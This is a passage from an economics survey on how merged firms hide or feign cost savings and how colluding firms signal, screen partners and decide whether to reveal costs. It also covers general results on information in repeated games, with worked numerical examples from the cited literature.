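The numerator of the critical discount factor $\delta^*$ is the profit the firm gives up each period by hiding its saving. The denominator is the fall in its profit when its rivals react. If the firm would earn at least as much after they react as it does while hiding, $\delta^*$ is 1 or more and the firm won't hide its saving, however patient it is.

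In Harrington's example, three firms with unit costs of 50 each charge 56.25 before two of them merge. If the merger doesn't lower costs, the merged firm charges 59.04 and its rival 57.45. If the rival could observe the merged firm's costs, a saving of at least 4.65 per unit would bring the merged firm's price back to 56.25 or below. But a sufficiently patient firm can hide any saving up to 10.79, more than a fifth of its unit cost. An authority that approved the merger because it correctly expected a saving between 4.65 and 10.79 could still see prices rise.

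Larger savings are harder to hide because the cost of hiding grows with the square of the saving, while the reaction the firm avoids grows roughly in proportion to the saving. Applying the formula to Harrington's example gives a critical discount factor of 0.38 for a saving of 3, 0.67 for a saving of 6 and 0.96 for a saving of 10.

A hidden saving can benefit the rival more than the merged firm. With a saving of 6, hiding it rather than making it public raises the merged firm's profit by about 14 per period and the rival's by about 57. The rival gains because the merged firm keeps its price high only as long as the rival doesn't know about the saving.

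Harrington presents this as one possible outcome, since other equilibria are likely to exist. He concludes that authorities shouldn't dismiss claims of savings, but should consider reviewing a merger afterwards if its approval depended on the firms passing savings on to buyers.

### How rivals' ownership affects hidden savings

Leccese, Sweeting and Tao (2024), in *Should We Expect Merger Synergies To Be Passed Through to Consumers?*, calculate how patient a merged firm would have to be to hide a cost saving in a range of markets. In their main example, three firms each have a unit cost of 4. If two of them merged without a saving, their price would rise from 9.03 to 10.33. Their unit cost would have to fall to 2.27 to keep prices unchanged. Even with a saving that large, the merged firm would still charge 10.33 if its discount factor was at least 0.21.

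The required discount factor is so low that it can be met even if the merged firm's cost might leak. If the cost becomes public with probability $\phi$ each period, the firm effectively discounts the future by $\delta(1-\phi)$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-in-five chance of a leak each period, this is 0.76, still far above the required 0.21.

Hiding a saving is easiest when few firms own the competing products. A rival with several products or a large market share tends to respond more strongly to a price cut, so the merged firm loses more by revealing its saving. When Leccese and colleagues replaced the single rival in their example with three single-product rivals, and adjusted costs to keep the merging firms' pre-merger prices the same, no discount factor below 1 supported hiding the saving. They also simulated markets with six products under three forms of demand. In all 108,000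 comparisons for each form, more concentrated ownership of the rival products lowered the critical discount factor.

They then applied the formula to hypothetical mergers between American beer suppliers, using Miller and Weinberg's estimates of costs and demand. The critical discount factor is between 0.44 and 0.75 for the six mergers that don't involve Anheuser-Busch, and between 1.39 and 4.56 for the four that do. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so in those four mergers the merged firm would never hide a saving large enough to keep prices at their pre-merger level. When the largest firm is one of the merging parties, the remaining rivals are smaller and respond less.

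If Miller and Coors merged and saved 16.7% of their costs, but priced as if they had saved only 0.9%, their prices would be 9.5% higher than if the saving were public and 4.6% higher than before the merger. In a local market with quarterly sales of \$1.3 million, buyers would lose \$47,600 a quarter and rival brewers would gain \$33,200. The merged firm would gain very little, because 16.7% is close to the largest saving it would be willing to hide.

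### Pretending to have saved

Under quantity competition, a firm whose merger did not lower its costs may produce as much as if it had, as in the pooling example from Sweeting and colleagues mentioned earlier.

The price in that example is 100 minus twice total output. Two firms with unit costs of 20 merge, leaving one rival with a unit cost of 16. If the merged firm's unit cost fell to 1, total output would be the same as before the merger, with the merged firm making 19 units and its rival 11.5. If the merger saved nothing and everyone knew it, the merged firm would make 12.7 units and its rival 14.7.

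A merged firm with no saving earns 361 per period by making 19 units anyway. It could earn 406.1 for one period by making its best short-run output of 14.25, but its rival would then expand and it would earn 320.9 from then on. The critical discount factor is therefore

$$\delta^* = \frac{406.1 - 361}{406.1 - 320.9} \approx 0.53.$$

Buyers gain 183 per period from the pretence, and the rival loses 165. If the rival learned the truth, the two firms' combined profit would rise by about 125. In Harrington's example of price competition, by contrast, learning the truth lowers both firms' profits.

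More rivals make the pretence easier to sustain because their combined output responds more strongly to the merged firm's. Under price competition, however, more rivals make a saving harder to hide. When Sweeting and colleagues add rivals and adjust their costs to keep the merged firm's pre-merger output the same, the critical discount factor falls to 0.36 with two rivals and 0.31 with three. This result also holds for differentiated products with linear demand, but under standard logit demand, a common model of consumer choice, the number and ownership of rivals make no difference.

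Concentration among a merged firm's rivals is a warning sign for a competition authority, whether firms compete on price or quantity. It makes a merged firm that competes on price more likely to keep its savings rather than pass them on to buyers, and it usually makes one that competes on quantity less likely to expand output to imitate an efficient firm. The merging firms' own market shares don't determine whether the merged firm will pass its savings on. They do determine, in several standard models, how large a saving is needed to keep prices unchanged, which is why some economists have proposed screening mergers mainly by those shares.

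## Collusion: screening partners and deciding whether to reveal costs

Most of the equilibria described so far leave out the threat of punishment, which may allow firms to share monopoly profits by deterring them from undercutting one another. Firms that can make this threat have new things to learn about their rivals. A firm that wants to raise its price needs to know whether its rival will follow. Firms that already collude would like the one with the lowest costs to do most of the producing, so they want to know which one it is. Firms must find out who is willing before they can collude, but they can then collude for years without learning each other's costs, and they often earn more that way.

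### Waiting for a rival to go first

*Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) studies two firms that try to reach high prices without talking. Each firm chooses a high or a low price every period. In one example, each firm earns 1 if both prices are high and nothing if both are low. If only one firm charges the high price, it loses 1 and its rival earns 2.

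A patient firm has a discount factor of 0.8, while an impatient one cares only about current profit and so always charges the low price. Each firm knows only its own type. Two patient firms that each know the other is patient can keep prices high by threatening to return to low prices permanently if either cheats. A firm that cheated would gain 1 today but lose 1 in every later period, and those losses have a present value of 4.

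A firm that raises its price first risks a loss because its rival may not follow. Suppose a patient firm raises its price while its rival waits. If the rival is also patient, it follows in the next period, and the first firm earns a total of 3 (a loss of 1 now, then future profits worth 4). If the rival is impatient, the firm loses 1 now and 1 more in the next period, when it keeps its price high to see whether the rival will follow, for a discounted total of −1.8. If the firm expects its rival to wait, it should therefore raise its price only if the probability that the rival is patient exceeds 1.8/4.8, or 0.375.

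Above this threshold, Harrington and Zhao look for an equilibrium in which patient firms randomise. A firm that was sure a patient rival would raise its price now would prefer to wait, because it could earn 2 today and join in tomorrow. A firm that was sure its rival would wait would go first. So each patient firm raises its price with some probability $q$ between 0 and 1. If neither firm does, the probability $\alpha$ that each assigns to the other being patient falls to

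$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha(1-q)}{1-\alpha q}.$$

In the example, $q$ is about $0.335 - 0.126/\alpha$. The table follows two patient firms that each start out thinking the other has only an even chance of being patient.

| Period | Belief that the rival is patient | Chance that a patient firm raises its price | Chance that two patient firms are still waiting at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.4% | 100% |
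| 5 | 0.43 | 4.3% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.6% | 42% |
| Limit | 0.375 | 0 | 36% |

Each period without a price rise makes the firms more pessimistic and so less likely to try one. Their belief never quite reaches the threshold at which they would give up. But the chance of a price rise shrinks so fast that, in this example, two firms that are both willing to collude have a 36% chance of never doing so.

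Bayes' rule gives this figure. Each period of waiting multiplies the odds that a firm is patient by $1-q$, the probability that a patient firm would have waited. The odds fall from 1 (a belief of 0.5) towards 0.6 (a belief of 0.375), so a patient firm whose rival never moves waits forever with probability 0.6, and the probability that both wait forever is 0.36. If the firms started with a belief of 0.8, the odds would start at 4 and the probability of never colluding would be about 2%.

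The failure depends on a firm losing profit when it raises its price alone. If firms earn nothing at the low price, and a firm that raises its price alone also earns nothing, it loses nothing by trying. Harrington and Zhao show that patient firms then raise their prices with the same probability every period, however pessimistic they have become, and eventually succeed. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a collusive profit equal to half the profit from cheating, that probability is 34%.

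When the firms would divide the collusive profit unequally, the one with more to gain is less likely to raise its price first. In this costless case, a firm that would get 70% of the profit raises its price with probability 0.21, and its rival does so with probability 0.49. The firm with the larger share gains so much from colluding that it would raise its price at once unless there were a good chance that its rival would.

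Slow learning wastes most of the value of collusion. If each firm initially believes its rival is patient with probability 0.5, a patient firm in the costly example expects to earn a total of 0.68 from the waiting game. It would expect 2.5 if both firms' types were public from the start, and nothing if neither firm ever tried to collude. It would expect 2 in another equilibrium, where every patient firm raises its price in the first period and both firms take a failure to do so as proof of impatience. Harrington and Zhao concentrate on the waiting game because collusion takes time to develop in experiments and in real markets.

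### A price rise as a signal and as a test

A firm that raises its price signals that it is patient, since an impatient firm would never do so. If it keeps the price high for another period, it also screens its rival, because only a patient rival will follow. In the waiting game, a firm bears the cost of both signaling and screening before it knows whether collusion is possible.

These costs can be large. Harrington and Zhao cite a study by Clark and Houde of filling stations in Quebec, where charging a few cents per litre more than rivals for a few hours could cut a station's sales for the day by 35–50%. American airlines reduced such costs by announcing fare increases in advance and, if rivals did not announce similar ones, withdrawing them before selling any tickets at the higher fares. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, described such a price rise as "the offer of a unilateral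 contract" that rivals accept by raising their own prices.

Partners can also start with low stakes, so that each loses little if the other turns out to be untrustworthy. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004) points to a 2002 model by Joel Watson in which partners have fixed, private types and the stakes of their relationship change over time.

The price-setting example shows how this could work, and why the first step can't be too small. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is patient with probability 0.2, and suppose impatient firms weight next period's profit at 0.4 instead of zero. The firms first try the high price on a fraction $s$ of their sales, and extend it to all sales if both take part. A firm that takes part instead of undercutting gives up $s$ in current profit, whatever its rival does. A patient firm gets a 20% chance of future collusion worth 4 in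 return, so it will take part if $s$ is below 0.8. An impatient firm would take part only to cheat once the high price covered all sales. That gives it a 20% chance of gaining 2 next period, which it values at 0.16 today, so it will undercut right away if $s$ is above 0.16.

A trial on between 16% and 80% of sales therefore separates patient firms from impatient ones. A trial on less than 16% would attract impatient firms, and a trial on all sales would cost patient firms too much. Between 16% and 80%, a smaller trial costs less.

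### Trading market share when costs keep changing

Suppose the firms are willing to collude but don't know each other's costs. An ideal cartel would charge the highest price buyers will pay and let the lowest-cost firm make everything. But a high-cost firm would claim to have low costs in order to sell more.

Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, show how a cartel can overcome this when each firm's cost is drawn afresh every period. A firm that reports high costs gives up sales today and receives a larger market share later. If costs can take only a limited number of values, firms will sometimes have equal costs, and the cartel can then shift sales to the firms that gave them up earlier without raising production costs. Athey and Bagwell prove that sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as they would if everyone knew all costs and they colluded perfectly.

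For example, suppose two firms serve buyers who want one unit in total and will pay up to 2.1 for it. Each firm's cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability, redrawn every period, and the discount factor is 0.9. The firms announce their costs, charge 2.1, and let the lower-cost firm sell everything. If their costs are equal, they normally split sales evenly, but a firm that announced a cost of 2 in the previous period, when its rival's cost was 1, gets 70% of sales.

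A high-cost firm that reports low costs sells half a unit more on average, at a margin of 0.1 per unit, so it gains 0.05. But by lying it either loses its own right to the larger share next period or gives its rival that right. The right matters only when costs are equal, which happens half the time, and it then adds 0.2 units of sales at an average margin of 0.6. It is therefore worth 0.06 next period, or 0.054 today, slightly more than the 0.05 the firm gains by lying, so the firm reports truthfully. A low-cost firm has no reason to report high costs, because it would lose 0.55 today.

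Each firm earns 0.425 per period under this scheme, compared with 0.3 if the firms charged 2.1 and always split sales evenly, and 0.25 if they competed. A firm could gain at most 1.1 by undercutting the agreed price, but would then lose about 1.6 if the cartel collapsed into competition. The small margin on high-cost sales limits the gain from lying about costs. If buyers would pay 2.5, lying would be more tempting. If each firm's share of sales depended only on the previous period, even giving a firm the whole market in periods of equal cost would not compensate it enough for admitting a high cost. The firms would have to spread the compensation over a longer time.

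The scheme requires firms to treat one another differently depending on what each has reported. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico study cartels that must instead treat all members alike after any history. To stop high-cost firms from posing as low-cost ones, such a cartel has to make low-cost firms charge less, follow low prices with a price war, or both, and each lowers its members' profits. They find that in a wide range of settings the best such cartel has no price wars and charges the same price whatever its members' costs. If the firms are too impatient to sustain this, low-cost firms may charge less, which reduces the temptation to cheat.

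Patra and Sekiguchi (2021), in *Full Collusion with Entry and Incomplete Information*, add a fee that each of two firms must pay in each period it wants to operate. The fee makes perfect collusion easier. A high-cost firm that knows its rival has low costs can be kept out by making it expect to earn less than the fee. In some cases only one firm needs to announce its cost. That firm operates if its cost is low, and otherwise the other firm does. Patra and Sekiguchi point out that less communication also leaves less evidence for competition authorities to find.

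### Why firms with permanent costs may prefer not to learn

Trading market share works badly if costs never change. A firm with lower costs than its rival today will always have lower costs, so any sales it gives up later go to a less efficient producer. Athey and Bagwell (2008), in *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, find that the best cartel in this case often makes no use of cost information. The firms all charge the highest price buyers will pay, split the market equally, and learn nothing about each other's costs.

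The result requires that buyers want a fixed amount at any price up to a maximum $r$, and that firms are patient enough. It also requires either that the distribution of costs is log-concave or that $r is far enough above the highest possible cost. The distribution is log-concave if $F(c)/f(c)$ never falls as $c$ rises, where $F(c)$ is the probability that a firm's cost is below $c$ and $f(c)$ is the density of costs at $c$. This is true of uniform, normal and exponential distributions, among others.

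The proof starts from what it takes to stop one type of firm from imitating another. Let $R(c)$ and $m(c)$ be the average revenue and market share that a firm with cost $c$ expects over the life of the cartel. A firm that behaves throughout as if its cost were $\hat c$ earns $R(\hat c) - c\,m(\hat c)$. For every type to prefer its own role, $m$ can't rise with cost. Profit must also increase by $m(c)$ for each unit by which a firm's cost is lower, since a firm with slightly lower costs could always copy its neighbour and save that much. Adding up these increases from the highest cost $\bar c$ downwards, and averaging over all the costs a firm might have, gives its expected profit as

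$$U(\bar c) + E\!\left[\,m(c)\,\frac{F(c)}{f(c)}\right],$$

where $U(\bar c)$ is the profit of the highest-cost type. The ratio $F/f$ appears because giving more sales to a firm with cost $c$ raises the profit of every type with lower costs, and $F(c)$ is the probability of those types.

With two identical firms, $m$ has to average one half. Because $m$ can't rise with cost, the highest-cost type's share is at most one half, and it earns at most $r - \bar c$ on each unit it sells. So $U(\bar c)$ is greatest when all types have equal shares and the price is $r$. The other term gives the most weight to sales by high-cost types, because $F/f$ is largest for them. Since $m$ can't rise with cost, this term is also greatest with equal shares, so one price and equal shares maximise both terms.

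Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers want one unit and will pay up to 1.5. The table compares ways of running the market. In the two-group arrangement, a firm with costs below one half undercuts a firm with costs above one half and makes all the sales.

| Arrangement | Average price | Average production cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, equal shares | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
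| Two groups | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| Lowest-cost firm always sells | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Perfect collusion with publicly known costs | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Sorting the firms fully by cost saves 0.17 per unit but lowers the average price by 0.83. A firm with a cost of 1 sells nothing under full sorting, so if the winning price were above 1, it could profit by imitating a lower-cost firm. The winning price therefore cannot exceed 1. The resulting profit of 0.167 equals what the firms would earn by competing for one period. Athey and Bagwell show that this equality holds in any equilibrium where costs are permanent and the lowest-cost firm always sells, and that such an equilibrium may not exist if firms are too patient.

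The firms can't get around the formula by revealing their costs in a short price war and then colluding with full knowledge, because the formula covers the whole life of the cartel, including the price war. If a reputation for low costs brings extra sales forever, firms will give up a great deal of profit to acquire it, which makes the price war expensive.

Sharing the market at a price of 1.5 is itself an equilibrium in this example if the discount factor is at least 0.75. A low-cost firm has the most to gain from undercutting. To deter it, Athey and Bagwell use a punishment in which the firms share the market at a low price, with some chance each period of returning to the high one. The punishment also treats low-cost and high-cost firms alike, so it works even if the firms know nothing about each other's costs.

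A cartel of this kind removes both parts of the effect of learning. Firms don't gain from knowing each other's costs, and they have no reason to distort prices to influence beliefs, because rivals learn nothing about costs from prices within the agreement. The cartel's prices stay the same when costs differ. The signalling prices described earlier can also be high without collusion, but they vary far more than costs do. Athey and Bagwell note that many accounts of real cartels report rigid prices and stable market shares.

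### Cost distributions and changes that make some sorting worthwhile

When the cost distribution is not log-concave and buyers won't pay much more than the highest cost, the cartel can do better by sorting firms roughly by cost. In an example from the 2004 working paper, costs lie between 0 and 1, buyers will pay up to 1.2, and most firms have costs above two thirds, while a few are below one third. In the first period, firms with costs below two thirds charge less than the others. From then on everyone charges 1.2, but if only one firm charged the lower price in the first period, it keeps a larger market share.

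High-cost firms would undercut the agreed price if they had nothing to lose, so they can't be shut out completely, which limits the gain from sorting. Suppose a firm has a 93.3% chance of a cost above two thirds and a 6% chance of one below one third, with costs spread evenly within each third. At a discount factor of 0.9, sorting raises profit per firm from 0.2044 to 0.2050 per period, or about 0.3%. The example is interesting mainly for the pattern an outsider would see, a price war followed by high prices and market shares that reflected who had fought hardest. Athey and Bagwell mention an account of the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, that describes this pattern after Archer Daniels Midland started a price war in the early 1990s.

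Sorting is more useful if costs sometimes change. Athey and Bagwell show that when each firm's costs can be either high or low, firms that are more patient than they need to be to sustain a single price can always do at least slightly better by trading market share between odd and even periods. The firm with low costs in the odd period sells more in that period and less in the even one. This achieves little if that firm will probably still have low costs in the even period.

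In one example, costs are 1 or 2, each firm has a 90% chance of keeping the same cost, and the discount factor is 0.764. Trading lowers the average production cost from 1.5 to 1.494, while always using the lower-cost firm would lower it to 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.854 and a slightly longer memory, the average falls to 1.41. Even extremely patient firms can't get it below 1.37 with this type of scheme.

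Firms can collude perfectly if they are patient relative to how long costs last. In another example, a discount factor of 0.69 is enough when a low-cost firm has a 70% chance of still having low costs next period, a high-cost firm has a 50% chance of switching to low costs, and buyers will pay up to 2.1. A firm that admits to high costs while its rival has low costs gets the whole market in the next period if both firms then have low costs.

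Persistent costs also make it harder for firms to sustain a single price, because a firm whose costs are permanently low has less to fear from a price war than one whose costs might rise. If costs are 1 or 2 and buyers will pay up to 2.2, sustaining a single price requires a discount factor of at least about 0.75 when costs have a 90% chance of staying the same, and at least about 0.86 when costs are permanent.

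### Sloping demand and quantity competition

So far demand has not depended on the price. In a supplement to the published article, Athey and Bagwell (2008) let demand slope downwards. The formula for expected profit still holds, with quantities in place of market shares, but its two terms are now largest at different prices. The highest-cost type earns most if the common price is its monopoly price. Lower-cost types earn most if the price is low, because their cost advantage then applies to more sales.

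A single price is therefore no longer always best, though it still is if demand is inelastic enough. In general, Athey and Bagwell expect partial pooling, in which firms whose costs fall in the same range charge the same price. They expect similar behavior when firms sell differentiated products or set quantities, but do not prove it. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2016) cites a 2014 result by Marcin Pęski that complete pooling does not hold under more general demand.

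In the linear quantity model used earlier, the price is $A$ minus total output and the average cost is $c$. If two firms collude by each producing half of what a monopolist with cost $c$ would produce, they earn $(A-c)^2/8$ each on average. If they compete and know each other's costs, they earn $(A-c)^2/9 + 5v/9$ each on average, where $v$ is the variance of costs. In the example with $A$ at 100 and costs of 4 or 16, each firm earns about 1,013 under quotas and 920 under competition. But if the standard deviation of costs exceeds about 16% of $A-c$, firms earn more by competing with known costs than by colluding on quotas that ignore costs. A cartel in such an industry therefore has a strong reason to find out which firms are efficient.

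*Collusive Equilibrium in Cournot Oligopolies with Unknown Costs* (Chakrabarti, 2010) compares several ways for firms that set quantities to collude when they don't know each other's costs. They can pool, meaning that each firm produces the same amount whatever its costs. They can compete for one period, reveal their costs through their outputs, and collude from then on. Or they can tell each other their costs at the start and collude immediately, with quantities chosen so that no firm gains by lying. Among the equilibria compared, the best one with communication gives the highest joint profits. It avoids the period of competition that firms need if they can learn only from output.

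Chakrabarti's result is consistent with the case for a single price. His firms set quantities, while Athey and Bagwell's main result assumes fixed demand, which removes any benefit from letting total output vary with costs. His result also shows how repetition can make firms' cost reports credible. Goltsman and Pavlov proved that firms that compete only once usually can't communicate their costs, because every firm would like to seem efficient. In a lasting cartel, a firm's report affects its own quota for years, and the cartel can choose quotas that make lying unprofitable.

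### Price leadership, talk and buyers

When demand is fixed and products are identical, patient firms can collude without communicating. A tiny price difference can reveal which firm has the lower cost, with negligible loss. Escobar and Llanes show that firms lose more by not communicating when demand responds to price. They study two patient firms, one of which has private information that changes from time to time. That firm can reveal the information only through its actions.

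Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to its demand level minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Firm 2's demand level is always 100. Firm 1's is either 80 or 120, with a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, and only firm 1 knows which it is. When firm 1's demand level rises from 80 to 120, the best arrangement for the two firms together has firm 1 raise its price from 87 to 107 while firm 2 still charges 95. A period later, firm 2 raises its price to 105 and firm 1 goes up to 113, so an observer would see firm 1 as a price leader.

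In the period before its rival follows, firm 1 earns 8% less than it would at its best short-run price. But the delay barely reduces the two firms' combined profit, which would be only about 0.1% higher in this example if they could talk.

Firm 1 would also like to cut its price when its demand is strong. Firm 2 can't tell whether a particular cut is justified, but it can observe how often firm 1 makes them. In the equilibrium that Escobar and Llanes construct, firm 2 tolerates price cuts as long as they occur about as often as firm 1's demand would justify, and starts a punishment if they become too frequent. Unilateral price cuts can therefore occur in a cartel that is working as intended.

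This kind of signalling is more useful when private information lasts, because what rivals learn from a price stays true for longer. Escobar and Llanes find, in a model where firms choose whether to cooperate, that firms lose almost nothing by being unable to talk if they interact often and are patient relative to how quickly conditions change.

They also ask whether buyers lose when cartel members talk, using a model in which firms set quantities. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output. Firm 1's cost is 10 with probability 0.8 and 40 otherwise, redrawn every period and known only to firm 1. Firm 2's cost is always 20. If the firms don't talk, the cartel does best when firm 1 produces every period, because its cost is lower on average. If they do talk, firm 2 produces instead whenever firm 1's cost is 40.

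| Average per period | Cartel profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel without talk | 1,800 | 900 |
| Cartel with talk | 1,940 | 970 |

Buyers gain from the talk because the cartel charges 60 instead of 70 when firm 1's cost is high. Escobar and Llanes stress that this depends on the firms colluding perfectly whether or not they talk. If the same two firms competed and knew each other's costs, consumer surplus would average about 1,500. A competition authority that allowed the firms to exchange cost data would help buyers slightly if the cartel already existed, but would harm them much more if the exchange made the cartel possible.

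## General results on revealing, hiding and learning in repeated games

Game theorists have also studied private information in repeated games without assuming any particular market. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns began this work between 1965 and 1968, while researching arms control negotiations, and Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects their papers. Renault (2018), a survey with the same title, gives firms that don't know their rivals' production costs as an example of what the theory covers.

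### Why using information reveals it

In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, one player's gain is the other's loss. The state is drawn at random at the start and never changes. One player knows the state, while the other knows only the probability of each state. Both see every action, but the uninformed player doesn't see its payoffs during play, since these could reveal the state. Both care about their average payoff over a very long game. Firms' interests are less opposed, because all of them can gain from a higher price, but the assumption isolates the harm to the informed player from having its actions watched.

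Suppose all the buyers are in town A or all are in town B, with equal probability, and only firm 1 knows which. Each period firm 1 picks a town to sell in and firm 2 picks a town to guard. Firm 1 takes 1 from firm 2 if it sells where the buyers are while firm 2 guards the other town. Its payoffs in the two states are

$$\text{buyers in A: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{buyers in B: } \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

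where the top row means selling in A and the left column means guarding B.

If the firms met only once, firm 1 would go to the buyers and earn 1/2 on average. If it did the same in a long game, firm 2 would know where the buyers were after the first period and guard that town, so firm 1 would earn nothing from then on. Firm 1 does better if it ignores what it knows and chooses a town by coin toss every period, which earns it 1/4 per period on average whatever firm 2 does.

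Firm 1 can't do better than this in the long run. Firm 2 can track the average amount firm 1 would have earned per period so far if the buyers were in A, and the same average if they were in B. If only one average is above 1/4, firm 2 guards that town. If both are, it guards each town with a probability proportional to how far that town's average exceeds 1/4. This holds both averages to about 1/4, and firm 2 doesn't need to know firm 1's strategy. The method comes from a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell.

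If each 1 in the matrices is replaced with −1, firm 1 has a weak product in one of the towns and loses 1 if it is selling there when firm 2 attacks that town. If it hides its weakness by tossing a coin to choose where to sell, it loses an average of 1/4 per period. If it always sells in the other town, firm 2 learns where the weakness is, but firm 1 loses nothing.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases. Let $p$ be the probability that firm 2 gives to state A, and let $u(p)$ be the most firm 1 can secure per period without using its information. The long-run value of the game is then the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never goes above the graph.) In the first example, $u(p) = p(1-p)$ is already concave, so firm 1 should reveal nothing. In the second, $u(p) = -p(1-p)$ is convex, and the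 smallest concave function nowhere below it is zero, which firm 1 achieves by revealing everything.

Firm 1 can secure this value by making its first action depend on the state and then no longer using its information. With suitable probabilities for that action, it can give firm 2 any set of posterior beliefs that average to the prior. It can't get more because firm 2's belief eventually settles. The squared changes in that belief add up to at most $p(1-p)$ on average, which is 1/4 if the states are equally likely. The belief can therefore move by 0.1 or more in at most 25 periods on average, however long the game lasts. When the belief hardly moves, firm 1 must act almost the same way in both states, so it earns little more than $u$ at the current belief. Renault's proof implies that in the first example firm 1's average payoff over $T$ periods is at most $1/4 + 1/\sqrt T$, or 0.35 over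 100 periods and 0.26 over 10,000.

### Revealing part of the truth

Sometimes firm 1 does best to reveal some of what it knows. Renault gives an example in which the states are equally likely and the payoffs are

$$\text{state A: } \begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{state B: } \begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If firm 1 reveals the state, firm 2 picks the middle column in state A and the left column in state B, and firm 1 earns nothing. If firm 1 reveals nothing, firm 2 picks the right column, where firm 1's average payoff is zero in both rows.

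Suppose instead that firm 1 picks one row and keeps to it, choosing the top row with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. If firm 2 sees the top row, it believes the state is A with probability 3/4. The three columns then cost it 3, 1 and 1 on average, so firm 1 earns at least 1 on average whichever column firm 2 chooses. Firm 2 has learned enough about the state to make the right column a losing choice, but not enough to avoid a loss by choosing another column. The same reasoning applies to the bottom row, with the states reversed.

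In a market, firm 1 also has to be believed. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, explains that the same concave function gives the payoff of someone who can commit in advance to a rule for disclosing information. In the earlier entry example, three incumbents in ten have low costs, and the entrant stays out if it thinks the probability of low costs is at least 41%. If an incumbent could commit, before learning its cost, to announce "low" whenever its cost was low and 62% of the time when it was high, the entrant would put the probability of low costs at 41% after hearing "low". It would then stay out 73% of the time. Without the commitment, a high-cost incumbent would always announce "low" and the entrant would ignore it. Messages can be informative without commitment only if each type of sender does equally well from every message it sometimes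 sends and no better from any other.

The theorem also changes when both players have private information, as rivals in an oligopoly usually do. Renault reports an example by Mertens and Zamir in which the most that player 1 can guarantee in the long run is −1/4, while the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to is 0. The result depends on which player can adapt to the other's way of revealing information, so the infinitely long game has no single value, although the values of finite games converge as the games get longer.

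If the state can change, hiding information doesn't keep beliefs fixed. In an example from *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), the uninformed player's belief drifts while the informed player reveals nothing, and the informed player should start revealing information once the belief reaches a certain point. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the theorem to games where the state is fixed but payoffs can depend in complicated ways on play in the distant future.

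### Players who want the same thing

When players' interests coincide, neither wants to hide anything, but they can still fail to act on what they know. In *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning*, Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) study two players who each decide every period whether to invest at a cost of $c$. Investing earns $1-c$ if conditions are good and both invest, and otherwise loses $c$. Conditions never change, and each player gets a private signal about them every period, so each eventually learns the truth. But neither knows how much the other has learned, and they can't talk.

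Suppose $c$ is 0.4, and a player thinks there is a 60% chance that conditions are good and a 60% chance that the other player invests if conditions are good. In a single period, the player expects to earn 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.04 from investing, so it doesn't invest. If both players always reason this way, they never invest, even after both have become sure that conditions are good.

Basu and colleagues construct equilibria that avoid this. The players first wait long enough to gather strong evidence, and then each invests if it is confident enough that conditions are good. If either doesn't invest, both wait for a fixed time and try again. Eventually, both always invest if conditions are good and never invest if they are bad. This works for any discount factor, but only patient players earn nearly as much as they would if they had known the conditions from the start, because waiting delays their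 payoffs.

### Patient firms that know their own profits

Most oligopolies lie between these extremes, because firms share an interest in high prices but each wants more of the sales. *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014) studies players who have fixed types, discount the future and see one another's actions. Each player's payoff depends only on its own type and everyone's actions, so a rival's cost affects a firm's profit only through what the rival does.

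Pęski also assumes that an arrangement exists in which all players reveal their types at the start, no player's payoff depends on which type it reports, and every player does strictly better than under punishment. Such an arrangement exists in almost all two-player games in which only one player has private information, and in standard oligopoly models with identical products. Pęski proves that when players are very patient, equilibria in which they reveal information in only a limited number of periods can come arbitrarily close to any equilibrium payoffs.

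In the oligopoly models, revealing costs once at the start is enough. This doesn't show that firms gain from revealing their costs, because they could reveal them and then ignore them. A cartel that charges a single price could do this and lose only one period's profit, which hardly matters to very patient firms. But for any given discount factor, the cartel would do better not to reveal costs at all.

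But Pęski shows that an arrangement that ignores costs is never the best available to patient firms if firms with different costs would choose different monopoly prices. Suppose the firms take turns serving the whole market, and each chooses its own best output on its turn. No firm has a reason to lie about its cost, because its share of the turns doesn't depend on what it reports. In the earlier example with a demand intercept of 100 and costs of 4 or 16, a firm that produces 45 units whatever its cost would gain 9 per turn by producing 48 units when its cost is 4 and 42 when its cost is 16. That is only about 0.5% of its profit, so the single price can still be nearly optimal. Larger gains have to come from giving the low-cost firm more of the sales.

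Firms can sometimes achieve those gains in full. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each of two firms has a cost of 20 or 58 with equal probability. To maximise joint profit, the lower-cost firm should act as a monopolist while the other produces nothing, and firms with equal costs should take turns. The table shows what a high-cost firm then earns per period.

| Rival's cost | Reports its cost truthfully | Claims a cost of 20 |
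|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 58 | 220.5 | 80 |
| Average | 110.25 | 60 |

A high-cost firm reports its cost truthfully if it doesn't know its rival's cost, but would lie if it knew that its rival's cost was 20. The firms therefore have to reveal their costs simultaneously. If they do, and are patient enough, each can earn about 655 per period on average, compared with 614 if they competed with known costs and 465 if they colluded on quotas that ignored costs.

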